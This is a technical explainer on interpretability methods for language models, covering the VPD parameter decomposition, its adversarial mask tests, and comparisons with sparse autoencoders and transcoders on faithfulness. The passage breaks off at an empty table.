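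Next, VPD predicts a causal importance g for every subcomponent at every token. One large transformer now makes all these predictions. It takes the activations that enter all 24 matrices (27,648 numbers per token) and returns 38,912 importances. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the target model has.

This transformer also reads the text in both directions, whereas the target model cannot see later tokens. Reading ahead is useful because whether the information at one token matters can depend on whether a later token uses it. But it also gives the predictor information the target model lacks. A predictor this powerful could do much of the language modelling itself if it could control exactly which weights were in use.

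The masks limit that control. A mask m is the number by which VPD multiplies a subcomponent, and the formula is

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a number from 0 to 1 that the predictor doesn't choose. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, then m equals r and could be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, then m is 0.7. So g sets a minimum, and the predictor can keep a subcomponent on but can't force it off.

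VPD then runs the network with each subcomponent multiplied by its mask. The masks differ between tokens, so the network uses slightly different weights at each token. VPD requires the output to match the target model's for every value of r. There are infinitely many values, so VPD tests only some of them, in two ways.

The stochastic test draws each r uniformly at random from 0 to 1. It also masks a random number of the 24 matrices and leaves the rest unchanged, so training covers single matrices, the full set and many combinations in between. The adversarial test instead uses gradient ascent, which adjusts r in small steps to increase the KL divergence from the target model's output.

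### Two parts that cancel

An example shows why both tests are useful. We can add two more parts to the split of W into A and B: P, with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), and −P. Both have rank 1, and they cancel, so the four parts still sum to W.

On the input (1, 0), A returns (2, 0), B returns (0, 0), P returns (0, 3) and −P returns (0, −3). These sum to (2, 0), the correct output. Suppose the predictor gives A an importance of 1 and the other three 0. If we remove all three, the output is still (2, 0). A method that only tested removing all three at once would accept this decomposition, even though P and −P have nothing to do with how W works. But if we remove only −P, the output becomes (2, 3).

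With a mask m₁ on P and a mask m₂ on −P, the output is (2, 3(m₁ − m₂)), and the squared error summed over its two entries is 9(m₁ − m₂)². When both masks are random, (m₁ − m₂)² averages 1/6, so the mean squared error is 1.5. Keeping one part and removing the other gives the largest error, 9.

Training can reduce this error in two ways. It can raise the importance of P and −P to 1, which fixes their masks at 1 but increases L0 from 1 to 3. Or it can shrink P and −P toward zero together. Shrinking is better because the parts still sum to W at every step and nothing else gets worse, so the useless pair disappears. If P and −P were real mechanisms that the network used separately on other inputs and that happened to cancel on this one, shrinking them would increase the error on those other inputs. VPD would then have to count both as important on this input.

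Random masks expose the problem in this example, but they are much worse at detecting the same flaw when it is spread over many parts. If P and −P are replaced with 100 pairs, each a hundredth of the size, the random errors mostly average out and the mean squared error falls from 1.5 to 0.015. The worst mask keeps all the positive parts and removes all the negative ones, and its squared error is still 9. A decomposition of a language model has thousands of parts, so it could look almost perfect under random masks and still have a serious flaw.

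When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, gradient ascent could find masks with worse-than-random reconstruction loss. They also repeated the main run with only the adversarial loss switched off. The run with the adversarial loss had lower cross-entropy loss, especially when r was small and the unnecessary subcomponents were almost completely removed.

### How strong should the adversary be?

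An adversary with no limits would be too strict. Suppose a network has 10,000 circuits that it isn't using on some input, and each randomly adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to the output. These contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1 in magnitude. An adversary that removed every negative contribution would raise the total to about 50. VPD would then have to treat thousands of unused circuits as necessary, and the decomposition would no longer be sparse.

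This noise resembles the 100 cancelling pairs, but VPD can separate the two cases by making the adversary use the same values of r on many texts. With the pairs, one fixed mask does damage on every input that points along (1, 0). The signs of the noise change from one input to the next, so a mask that keeps 5,000 positive contributions on one input will keep a random mixture on another, with a total of about 0.7.

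When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues do this directly, by optimising one set of r values for a whole batch of texts. That would be too slow during training, so they instead carry the values over from batch to batch and update them three times per step. Because the texts keep changing, the values can't easily adapt to any one text. The team admit that this shortcut isn't principled, since training could trap the adversary at values that do no harm, so they start each evaluation from new values.

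They also don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which combinations of parts someone might realistically remove to understand or edit the model, and requiring that those combinations work. By this standard, a mask that causes trouble on a few texts matters less than one that changes behaviour everywhere. This is sensible, but it makes mechanistic faithfulness a matter of degree that depends on what the user plans to do. Their published decomposition breaks under an adversary that takes many more steps.

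### The five loss terms

VPD adds up five losses, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

| Loss term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the target model's output under damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the target model's output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
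| Frequency minimality | An extra charge for subcomponents that are important at many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Size of Δ | Mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The two reconstruction losses enforce the third requirement. The stochastic loss also keeps training from stalling early and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average.

The importance minimality penalty enforces the second requirement. Its power p starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls steadily to 0.4. At p = 2, an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, so reducing it to zero makes little difference. At p = 0.4, it adds about 0.16. The penalty therefore gets closer to a count of the important subcomponents during training.

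Splitting a necessary subcomponent into two halves doubles this penalty, because both halves are necessary and so each has an importance of about 1. In an SAE with a squared penalty, by contrast, replacing one latent of value 1 with two identical latents of value 0.5 would halve the penalty.

The frequency term is there because a rank-1 part isn't necessarily simple. If two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction U, their sum is UV₁ᵀ + UV₂ᵀ = U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which also has rank 1. Importance minimality doesn't favor separating them, because it penalizes one subcomponent that is important at 16 tokens as much as two that are important at 8 tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its dot product with the input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

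The new term gives each subcomponent a penalty of s·log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of gᵖ over the batch. The penalty is 16 × log₂(17), or about 65, for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 8 × log₂(9), or about 51, for the two separate ones, so separating them lowers the penalty. Of the four requirements, simplicity is the one VPD meets in the most makeshift way. Bushnaq and colleagues give an information-theoretic argument for the formula, but they arrived at it largely by trial and error, and they say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a part is.

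The weight on Δ looks extreme because the entries of Δ are so small. Their mean square was 0.0000024 at the end of training, but the Δ term still made up about 24 of the total loss of 24.6.

### A lookup table in disguise

Bushnaq and colleagues use another counterexample to explain why removal has to work in any combination. Suppose we invent a separate low-rank part for every data point. Each part, used alone, gives exactly the right output on its own data point, so we give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. We also add one more part, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, with an importance of 0 on every data point.

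This decomposition meets most of the requirements. The parts sum to the weights, only one is active on each data point, and removing all the others leaves the output unchanged. But it explains nothing, because it is a lookup table of the training data that we could build from the network's outputs without looking at its weights. It would not be useful on a new input.

We can do this with W. On the input (1, 0) the correct output is (2, 0), and the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) produces it. On the input (1, 1) the correct output is (2, 1), and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) produces that. The leftover part has rows (−1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5).

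If we keep both invented parts and remove only the leftover, the output on the input (1, 0) is (3, 0.5) instead of (2, 0), because the second part returns (1, 0.5) when it should be irrelevant. The decomposition fails, and repairing it requires raising the importance of more parts or changing the parts themselves. The first invented part equals A, so a decomposition can fail even when an individual part is correct. This one fails because the parts interfere with each other on inputs where they should be inactive.

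Excluding interference also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text, and another set explains its output on a second. If the extra subcomponents don't interfere, the two sets together will reproduce both outputs. With the lookup table, the combined set would reproduce neither. In principle, researchers could keep joining explanations until they covered a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

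This argument fully applies only to a decomposition that passes the test for every mask. VPD checks a small sample of masks, so it penalises lookup tables, but some memorised parts may remain. Bushnaq and colleagues say it's unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine as they hope.

### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism may need more than one rank-1 matrix. Rotating a plane, for example, requires a rank-2 matrix, and many mechanisms will probably involve several layers. The last step is therefore to group the rank-1 subcomponents into parameter components. In the SPD work, the toy networks were simple enough for this to be done by eye, while VPD has an explicit method.

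It gives each possible grouping a cost, which is the sum over all groups of

s·(log₂k + α·r)

Here s is the number of tokens at which the group is important, k is the number of groups, and r is now the group's total rank, which for rank-1 subcomponents is taken to be the number in the group. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one of the k groups, and the second is the description length of the group's contents. The researcher chooses α to balance the two.

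Suppose there are 1,024 groups, α is 1, and two single subcomponents are each important at 100 tokens. Kept separate, they add 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200 to the score the algorithm tries to minimize. If they are always important at the same tokens, merging them lowers this to about 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200. If they are never important at the same token, the merged group is important at 200 tokens and adds about 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400, so it's better to keep them separate. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and keeps merging groups, usually choosing one of the few merges that give the lowest score. The final grouping is the one it had reached when further merges stopped lowering the score.

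The method compares importances only at the same token. If a mechanism uses a key subcomponent at one token and a query subcomponent at a later one, the method may never group them. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because they found that single subcomponents were usually interpretable. So their results are nearly all about rank-1 pieces of single matrices, and it is still unknown whether VPD can recover larger mechanisms in a language model.

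### The decomposed model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the 67-million-parameter model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads and one MLP, and takes up to 512 tokens as input. The researchers split six matrices in each layer (the attention query, key, value and output matrices, and the two MLP matrices), or 24 in total. They did not split the embedding matrix, which holds more than half of the model's parameters. It turns tokens into vectors and, in this model, also turns the final vectors back into predictions.

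Each layer started with 9,728 subcomponents: 3,072 and 3,584 for the two MLP matrices, 512 each for query and key, and 1,024 each for value and output. Only about a quarter of them were alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. A subcomponent counts as active at a token if its causal importance there is above 0.

| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | Active per token |
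|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, then, the model needs about 2% of its living subcomponents at any one token, or between eight and nine per matrix.

VPD's parts sum to the original weights, but in layer 1 that sum includes a large remainder that the method treats as irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The six matrices in a layer could each have a rank of up to 768, or 4,608 in total, and trained matrices usually have close to full rank. The 848 rank-1 subcomponents counted in layer 1 can supply a total rank of at most 848. If layer 1's matrices are also close to full rank, most of their rank must lie in Δ and in subcomponents that are almost never important.

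## Can a good reconstruction describe the wrong computation?

The remainder in layer 1 is a reminder that parts can sum to the right weights and still leave much of a matrix unexplained. Someone who says that a decomposition reproduces a network could be making any of these claims:

- it gives the same outputs as the target model;
- its parts sum to the target model's weights;
- its parts match the steps by which the target model computes its outputs.

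Braun and colleagues note that matching the weights guarantees matching the outputs, as long as the sum includes every part. The reverse doesn't hold, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Neither kind of match guarantees that the decomposition describes the network's steps correctly. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes a comparison with sorting algorithms. A program that swaps neighbouring entries until a list is in order gives the same result as one that sorts each half and merges the halves, so the sorted lists alone can't be used to tell which program ran.

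Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One commenter on transcoder work cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods. The difference still matters for editing a network, because changing a step in long multiplication has a different effect from changing a step in repeated addition.

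Nobody has a list of the true mechanisms in a language model, so researchers can't check the third claim directly. They either build a small system whose mechanisms they already know, or look for signs that a decomposition of a real model is arbitrary.

### SAEs on data with known features

An SAE describes a state, so the corresponding claim is that its latents match the features that make up the state. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. For each true feature, they found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the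 same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the simpler version, all the features were equally common. Three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance and found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number active can vary between inputs. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any of BatchTopK's columns. But plain TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

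The other version was closer to real data. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

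These features were independent of each other, unlike features in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery even harder. But TopK succeeded in the simpler version, so the failure isn't inherent to sparse reconstruction.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose learning they had restricted. One had a decoder fixed at random values, and another had a random encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder during training, but each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If the standard tests detect real features, ordinary SAEs should score much better on them than all three restricted versions.

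On Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, the tests mostly didn't distinguish ordinary SAEs from those with soft-frozen or random decoders. In one test, a language model describes a latent, and another copy uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Another test moves latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. In a third test, the single latent that best predicts a concept was about as accurate with a fully random decoder as with a trained one. An SAE with 73,728 latents will have some that match almost any concept by chance.

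The soft-frozen comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because soft-frozen latents can still learn a good deal. A column that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that one, whereas an untouched random column in this model would typically have about 0.02. The versions with truly random parts did clearly worse on some tests. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They propose the frozen versions as a standard baseline that a new kind of SAE should beat by a wide margin. They didn't test transcoders.

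### Variance that hides errors

Variance explained can also mislead when one direction varies far more than the rest, as in the earlier example of a wide entry and a narrow one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in real language models. A few dimensions take enormous values at a few tokens, so a single direction can carry 70–99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

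The same direction also made the SAEs unreliable across training runs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

For example, suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with value 6.25, because their second entries cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so its loss is the same for both solutions if the limit leaves room for the extra latent. Infinitely many such combinations exist, and each training run finds a different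 one. If a researcher removes the second latent of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, 3.75), which adds an error of 3.75 to an entry that was zero in the original activation.

This is the same problem as the cancelling parts P and −P in the earlier weight example. To check that it explained the rankings, Delisle and Tan removed only the piece of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, removing that piece did 88–100% as much harm as removing the whole latent.

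A penalty on the size of latents can fix this problem because it favours the single latent, which has a value of 10, over the two-latent solution, whose values sum to 12.5. On GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred in other runs from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Another fix, which Delisle and Tan recommend, is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top latents then recurred, and inserting the SAE degraded the target model by up to 44% less.

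Older SAEs with a ReLU and a size penalty didn't have this problem, and neither did two Gemma models in which the dominant direction was weaker. Even after the repair, only 44–68% of all latents recurred from run to run. Either each run finds only some of the model's features, or many latents aren't features of the model.

### A transcoder that memorises

Transcoders make a bolder claim than SAEs, because they describe a computation. Olah, at Anthropic, built a very small case in which this claim fails. The target network returns the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

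|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With ordinary data, in which each entry is usually zero and otherwise random, a sparse transcoder finds these same units. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one input, p, whose first three entries are 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a new latent that responded to p as a whole and output p, which is the correct answer because p has no negative entries.

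The target network has nothing that corresponds to this latent. The latent benefits the transcoder by reducing the number of active latents needed for p from three to one. In the experiments, how much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The problem appears at inputs close to p. For example, a transcoder can have a latent with value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) that adds this value to each of the first three output entries. On p the value is 1, so all three entries are correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the target network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1, 1, but this latent alone would give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. A reader of the transcoder would conclude that the three entries depend on one another, although the target network computes them separately.

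Language models' training text often contains repeated passages, so the conditions for this aren't unusual. But the language model may well memorise such passages itself, in which case a latent for one of them would be accurate. We can't tell from the transcoder's reconstruction error whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. At p, the target's Jacobian is nonzero only on the diagonal, because each output depends on one input, but the memorising latent adds nonzero entries off the diagonal. Olah penalised the difference between the target's Jacobian and the reconstruction's, estimating it with random vectors to save compute, and the memorising latent disappeared. Some of the remaining latents were still slightly wrong.

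It's unclear how well this would work in a large model. A transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by using latents that are barely active but have large weights, which change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the penalty. And if the target model stores features in superposition, its Jacobian contains interference that the transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to hold all of it with low confidence.

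The note also defends transcoders. A per-layer transcoder has to match the target model's real activations after every layer, which leaves little room for it to use a different computation. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory contents had to match after every step would probably be the same program.

### Skipped steps

That defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a toy network with a known circuit and finds that they can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

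The network takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer works on each pair separately, and a single neuron in its second layer combines the results. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. But the real network cannot give the answer without its second-layer neuron.

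The sparsity penalty encourages this, because one early latent incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of later ones. The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers across layers. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since no one knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

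### Parameter methods on networks with known mechanisms

Parameter decomposition meets the second claim by design, so the question is whether it does any better on the third. The early evidence comes from toy networks. In one of them, which Elhage and colleagues designed, the network squeezes its input features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W handles one feature, so a correct decomposition has one part per column. APD and SPD both found these parts, and SPD still found them after Bushnaq and colleagues added an identity matrix in the middle of the network.

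Even when APD's parts sum to the network's weights, the active parts could produce the right outputs through a different computation from the network's, as a transcoder could. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained APD to match some of the network's hidden activations.

The toy networks are also weaker evidence than the phrase "known mechanisms" suggests. APD's developers designed one of these networks to compute more functions than it has neurons, as a test of computation in superposition. Later analysis by others indicated that it probably exploits noise in its fixed input and output matrices instead. One of the developers agreed that this made it a worse test than they had hoped.

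### Does SPD just return whole matrices?

In a discussion of SPD, one reader argued that requiring the components to sum to the weights defeats the purpose. If a matrix acts on more features than it has dimensions, the reader said, SPD will return the whole matrix as one linear map, which explains nothing.

For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a matrix R rotates the plane. We might want one rank-1 part for each feature, each rotating its own feature correctly. Such parts exist, but because the features overlap, each part also responds to the other two features, and the parts sum to 1.5 times R. If we scale them down by a third so that they sum to R, we need all three for every input. Two rank-1 parts are enough to write R, so SPD will favor two parts that are nearly always active together and amount to R itself. The reader concluded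 that in a network with superposition, the right parts should sum to more than the weights.

The developer who replied agreed with the description but not the conclusion. If the network only rotates the plane, it treats the three features identically, so a single rotation is the correct account. Splitting it in three would describe the data rather than the network. If a nonlinearity follows the matrix and is active for only some inputs, the network does treat the features differently. SPD will usually split the matrix in that case, because it evaluates its parts by the network's final output. The developer added that in the group's theory of superposition, the weights of the separate circuits do sum to the weights of the network.

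The reader was not satisfied. SPD might return the second matrix of an MLP whole in every layer, because that matrix has no nonlinearity directly after it and writes to the residual stream, which runs all the way to the output. The reader had expected separate parts for separate results and took their absence as a sign that something was wrong. The developer thought returning the matrix whole would often be correct, since reading out each circuit separately at that point would add a lot of noise.

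The strongest version of the objection, that the method just returns the original matrices, plainly doesn't hold for VPD, SPD's successor. A matrix returned whole would have hundreds of subcomponents active at nearly every token, while VPD's decomposition averages eight or nine per matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues also found subcomponents of the second MLP matrices with quite narrow roles, such as predicting closing brackets. These results don't settle whether the splits are correct.

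### VPD under masks and attacks

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the 67-million-parameter model works when they remove parts that VPD considers unnecessary. They left out the remainder Δ in every case:

| What they kept | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks on unneeded subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
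| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in training when the target model had the same loss. A 0.01 rise in loss corresponds to losing almost a fifth of the training compute, because loss falls slowly near the end of training. At a loss of 3.02, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 15 for the target model.

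Keeping all the subcomponents tests the second claim, and the result is close to perfect. The other rows test the third. The model does better when random masks leave the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average than when all of them are removed. If they did nothing, every row would have the same loss, so together they still contribute something useful.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that including the importance-scaled masks in training gives almost perfect reconstruction under those masks, but they regard this as cheating because it doesn't mean that the parts capture more of the computation. For comparison, they cite a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, which recovered 10% of pretraining compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8–27% with unneeded parts masked in all four layers, but the two target models differ so much in size and training that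 the comparison is not very informative.

The adversarial attack is a harder test. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with one set of masks shared by 128 texts and measured the KL divergence from the target model:

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the attacked model still writes text that isn't entirely nonsensical. By 160 steps, it assigns high probability to wrong tokens and does far worse than a model that guessed uniformly, whose divergence would be at most 10.8. VPD's decomposition therefore fails its developers' strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness.

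The test has no natural equivalent for transcoders. An inactive transcoder latent has the value zero, so removing any combination of inactive latents leaves the output unchanged. A transcoder therefore passes automatically, whether or not its latents have anything to do with the target model. Because transcoders cannot fail this test, VPD's measured failure on it is not evidence in favour of transcoders.

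### Closing a bracket

On the prompt "< u , v", the target model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. To find which subcomponents this prediction depends on, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that would still produce ">". With plain masking, which removes everything outside the set, 14 subcomponents were enough. When the set also had to work under random masks and attacks on everything outside it, they needed 158.

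The small set looks like a better explanation because a person can follow it. Information about the opening bracket passes through layer 2's attention to the MLPs of layers 2 and 3, which raise the probability of ">". Removing two of the MLP subcomponents from the target model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model then predicts other closing symbols, such as ")".

But plain masking gets something important wrong, which becomes clear when the researchers remove layer 1's attention output at "v":

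| Where they removed it | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| From the target model | 0.015 |
| From the 158 subcomponents, under attack | 0.021 |
| From the 158 subcomponents, with plain masking | about 1.000 |

The target model needs layer 1's attention for this prediction. The attack gives nearly the same answer as the target model, but under plain masking the layer appears to make no difference.

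Plain masking fails here because it removes the parts of the model that favour other answers. A language model computes many possible continuations at once, and some of its parts suppress the wrong ones. When all the parts that favour other answers are gone, very little is needed to make ">" the most likely output. This also explains why the reduced networks predict the answer more confidently than the model they are supposed to explain. On the prompt "The princess lost", six subcomponents raise the probability of "her" from the target model's 0.586 to 0.895. Under attack, the same six subcomponents give "her" a probability below 0.0005.

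Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that looks for circuits by removing parts of a network, since most of it doesn't use adversarial attacks. The layer 1 case supports them because the evidence comes from the unmodified target model rather than their own definition of faithfulness.

The figure of 158 is less certain. The attack works on a single prompt, so it can exploit accidental features of that prompt. Sharing masks across many texts is meant to prevent this. Some of the 158 may be there only to block the attack. The true number is probably well above 14, but nobody has shown that it is as high as 158.

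### How much robustness is enough?

Even a good decomposition can't withstand every attack, as in the earlier example of 10,000 unused circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that such circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so an explanation that omits them is only "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". They accept this because the explanation is much shorter and still gives the right prediction in almost every case anyone would care about.

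They give the example of someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. That set of removals is very unlikely to match the pattern of noise on an unrelated text, but a systematic flaw in the decomposition could ruin the edit.

VPD's test may also be too strict because it works on individual rank-1 subcomponents. If two subcomponents belong to the same mechanism, an attack can remove one and keep the other, though no one studying the mechanism would want to separate them. Grouping the subcomponents before the test would prevent this, but VPD groups them only after training. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much difference this makes.

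These arguments only partly excuse the result at 320 steps. That attack used the same masks on 128 texts, so noise peculiar to one text can't easily explain a divergence of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues list this weakness as a limitation of their method and suspect that much greater robustness is possible. They suggest, among other things, concentrating the attack on sets of subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch. Combining the explanations of two texts would add exactly these subcomponents, so a decomposition that withstood this narrower attack could be safe for that purpose even if it still failed the general attack at 320 steps.

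## How do the two approaches compare on the same model?

Attacks on the masks can't be used to rank VPD against transcoders, because transcoders pass that test automatically. Bushnaq and colleagues ran several tests that do apply to both on their 67-million-parameter model. They also trained the transcoders themselves, and as of October 2026 nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the comparison. A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned the same model using the published subcomponents but did not compare them with transcoders.

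The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, using BatchTopK to keep between 8 and 64 of them active. Each transcoder run used 500 million tokens. The main VPD run used about 13 billion (400,000 batches of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long), or 26 times as many. The transcoders therefore got less training than VPD, though more text might not have helped them much.

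### Three ways to count active parts

A good decomposition adds little loss while using few active parts, so the main comparison plots added loss against their number. The counts of active parts are hard to compare across methods because a per-layer transcoder latent spans a whole MLP, a cross-layer transcoder latent can write to several MLP outputs, and a VPD subcomponent belongs to one of an MLP's two matrices.

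Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count in three ways: active parts per module (a transcoder layer or a single weight matrix), active parts per rebuilt MLP output, and the total quantity of numbers that the active parts contain. Suppose every method has 16 active parts per module. The dimensions of the 67-million-parameter model then give these counts, ignoring constant terms:

| Method | Per module | Per MLP output | Numbers in all active parts |
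|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 on average | 172,032 |
| VPD, MLP matrices only | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

The per-module count favours VPD, because it counts half an MLP as a whole one. It also favours cross-layer transcoders, because a latent that writes to four layers counts only once. Counting per MLP output corrects both problems, but it counts a per-layer latent with 1,536 numbers the same as a subcomponent with 3,840. Counting the numbers in each latent or subcomponent corrects for size, but a longer vector isn't necessarily harder to understand.

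VPD keeps the target model's 3,072 neurons between an MLP's two matrices, so the reader has to work out how subcomponents interact there. None of the three counts includes this work. Transcoders avoid it because each latent has its own simple nonlinearity.

The counts also exclude the computation used to choose which parts are active. A transcoder makes this choice with one encoder matrix per layer and a cutoff, while VPD uses the much larger predictor described earlier.

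Bushnaq and colleagues cite Occam's razor in preferring the explanation with fewer parts, if the parts use similar amounts of computational machinery. The parts compared here don't, so having fewer of them by one count alone would be weak evidence for either approach.

### Added loss with the usual training

The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD added less loss at a given sparsity on all three counts. Its lead on the third count is the most impressive because that count is the least favorable to VPD.

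However, VPD trains on the model's final output, which is also what the test measures. The transcoders were trained to match each MLP's output, so they could have used latents for details that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues concede the comparison is "arguably" somewhat unfair to activation-based methods.

Work on larger models suggests that this matters a good deal. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Google's Gemma 3 4B. On their own, these neurons did worse than transcoders. With a trained linear map added to correct the output, they gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. But they trained the linear map partly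 on KL divergence, which gave the neurons an advantage similar to VPD's.

### Training everything on the final output

To remove this advantage, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the same measure as VPD, the KL divergence between the final outputs. This required a decision about what each transcoder should receive as input, because an error in one layer changes what the next layer sees. They used three protocols:

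- **Clean-input:** the researchers replace all four MLPs, but each transcoder receives the residual stream that the original model would have produced at that layer.
- **Error-propagating:** they replace all four MLPs, and each transcoder receives the altered stream, including any errors from earlier transcoders.
- **Single-layer:** they replace one MLP at a time and average the results over the layers.

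Only the error-propagating protocol runs the replacement model independently of the original. A perfect copy of every MLP would add no loss under any of the three protocols. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders under each protocol and cross-layer transcoders under the clean-input and error-propagating protocols, then tested every model under all three.

| Method and training | Test | Added loss |
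|---|---|---|
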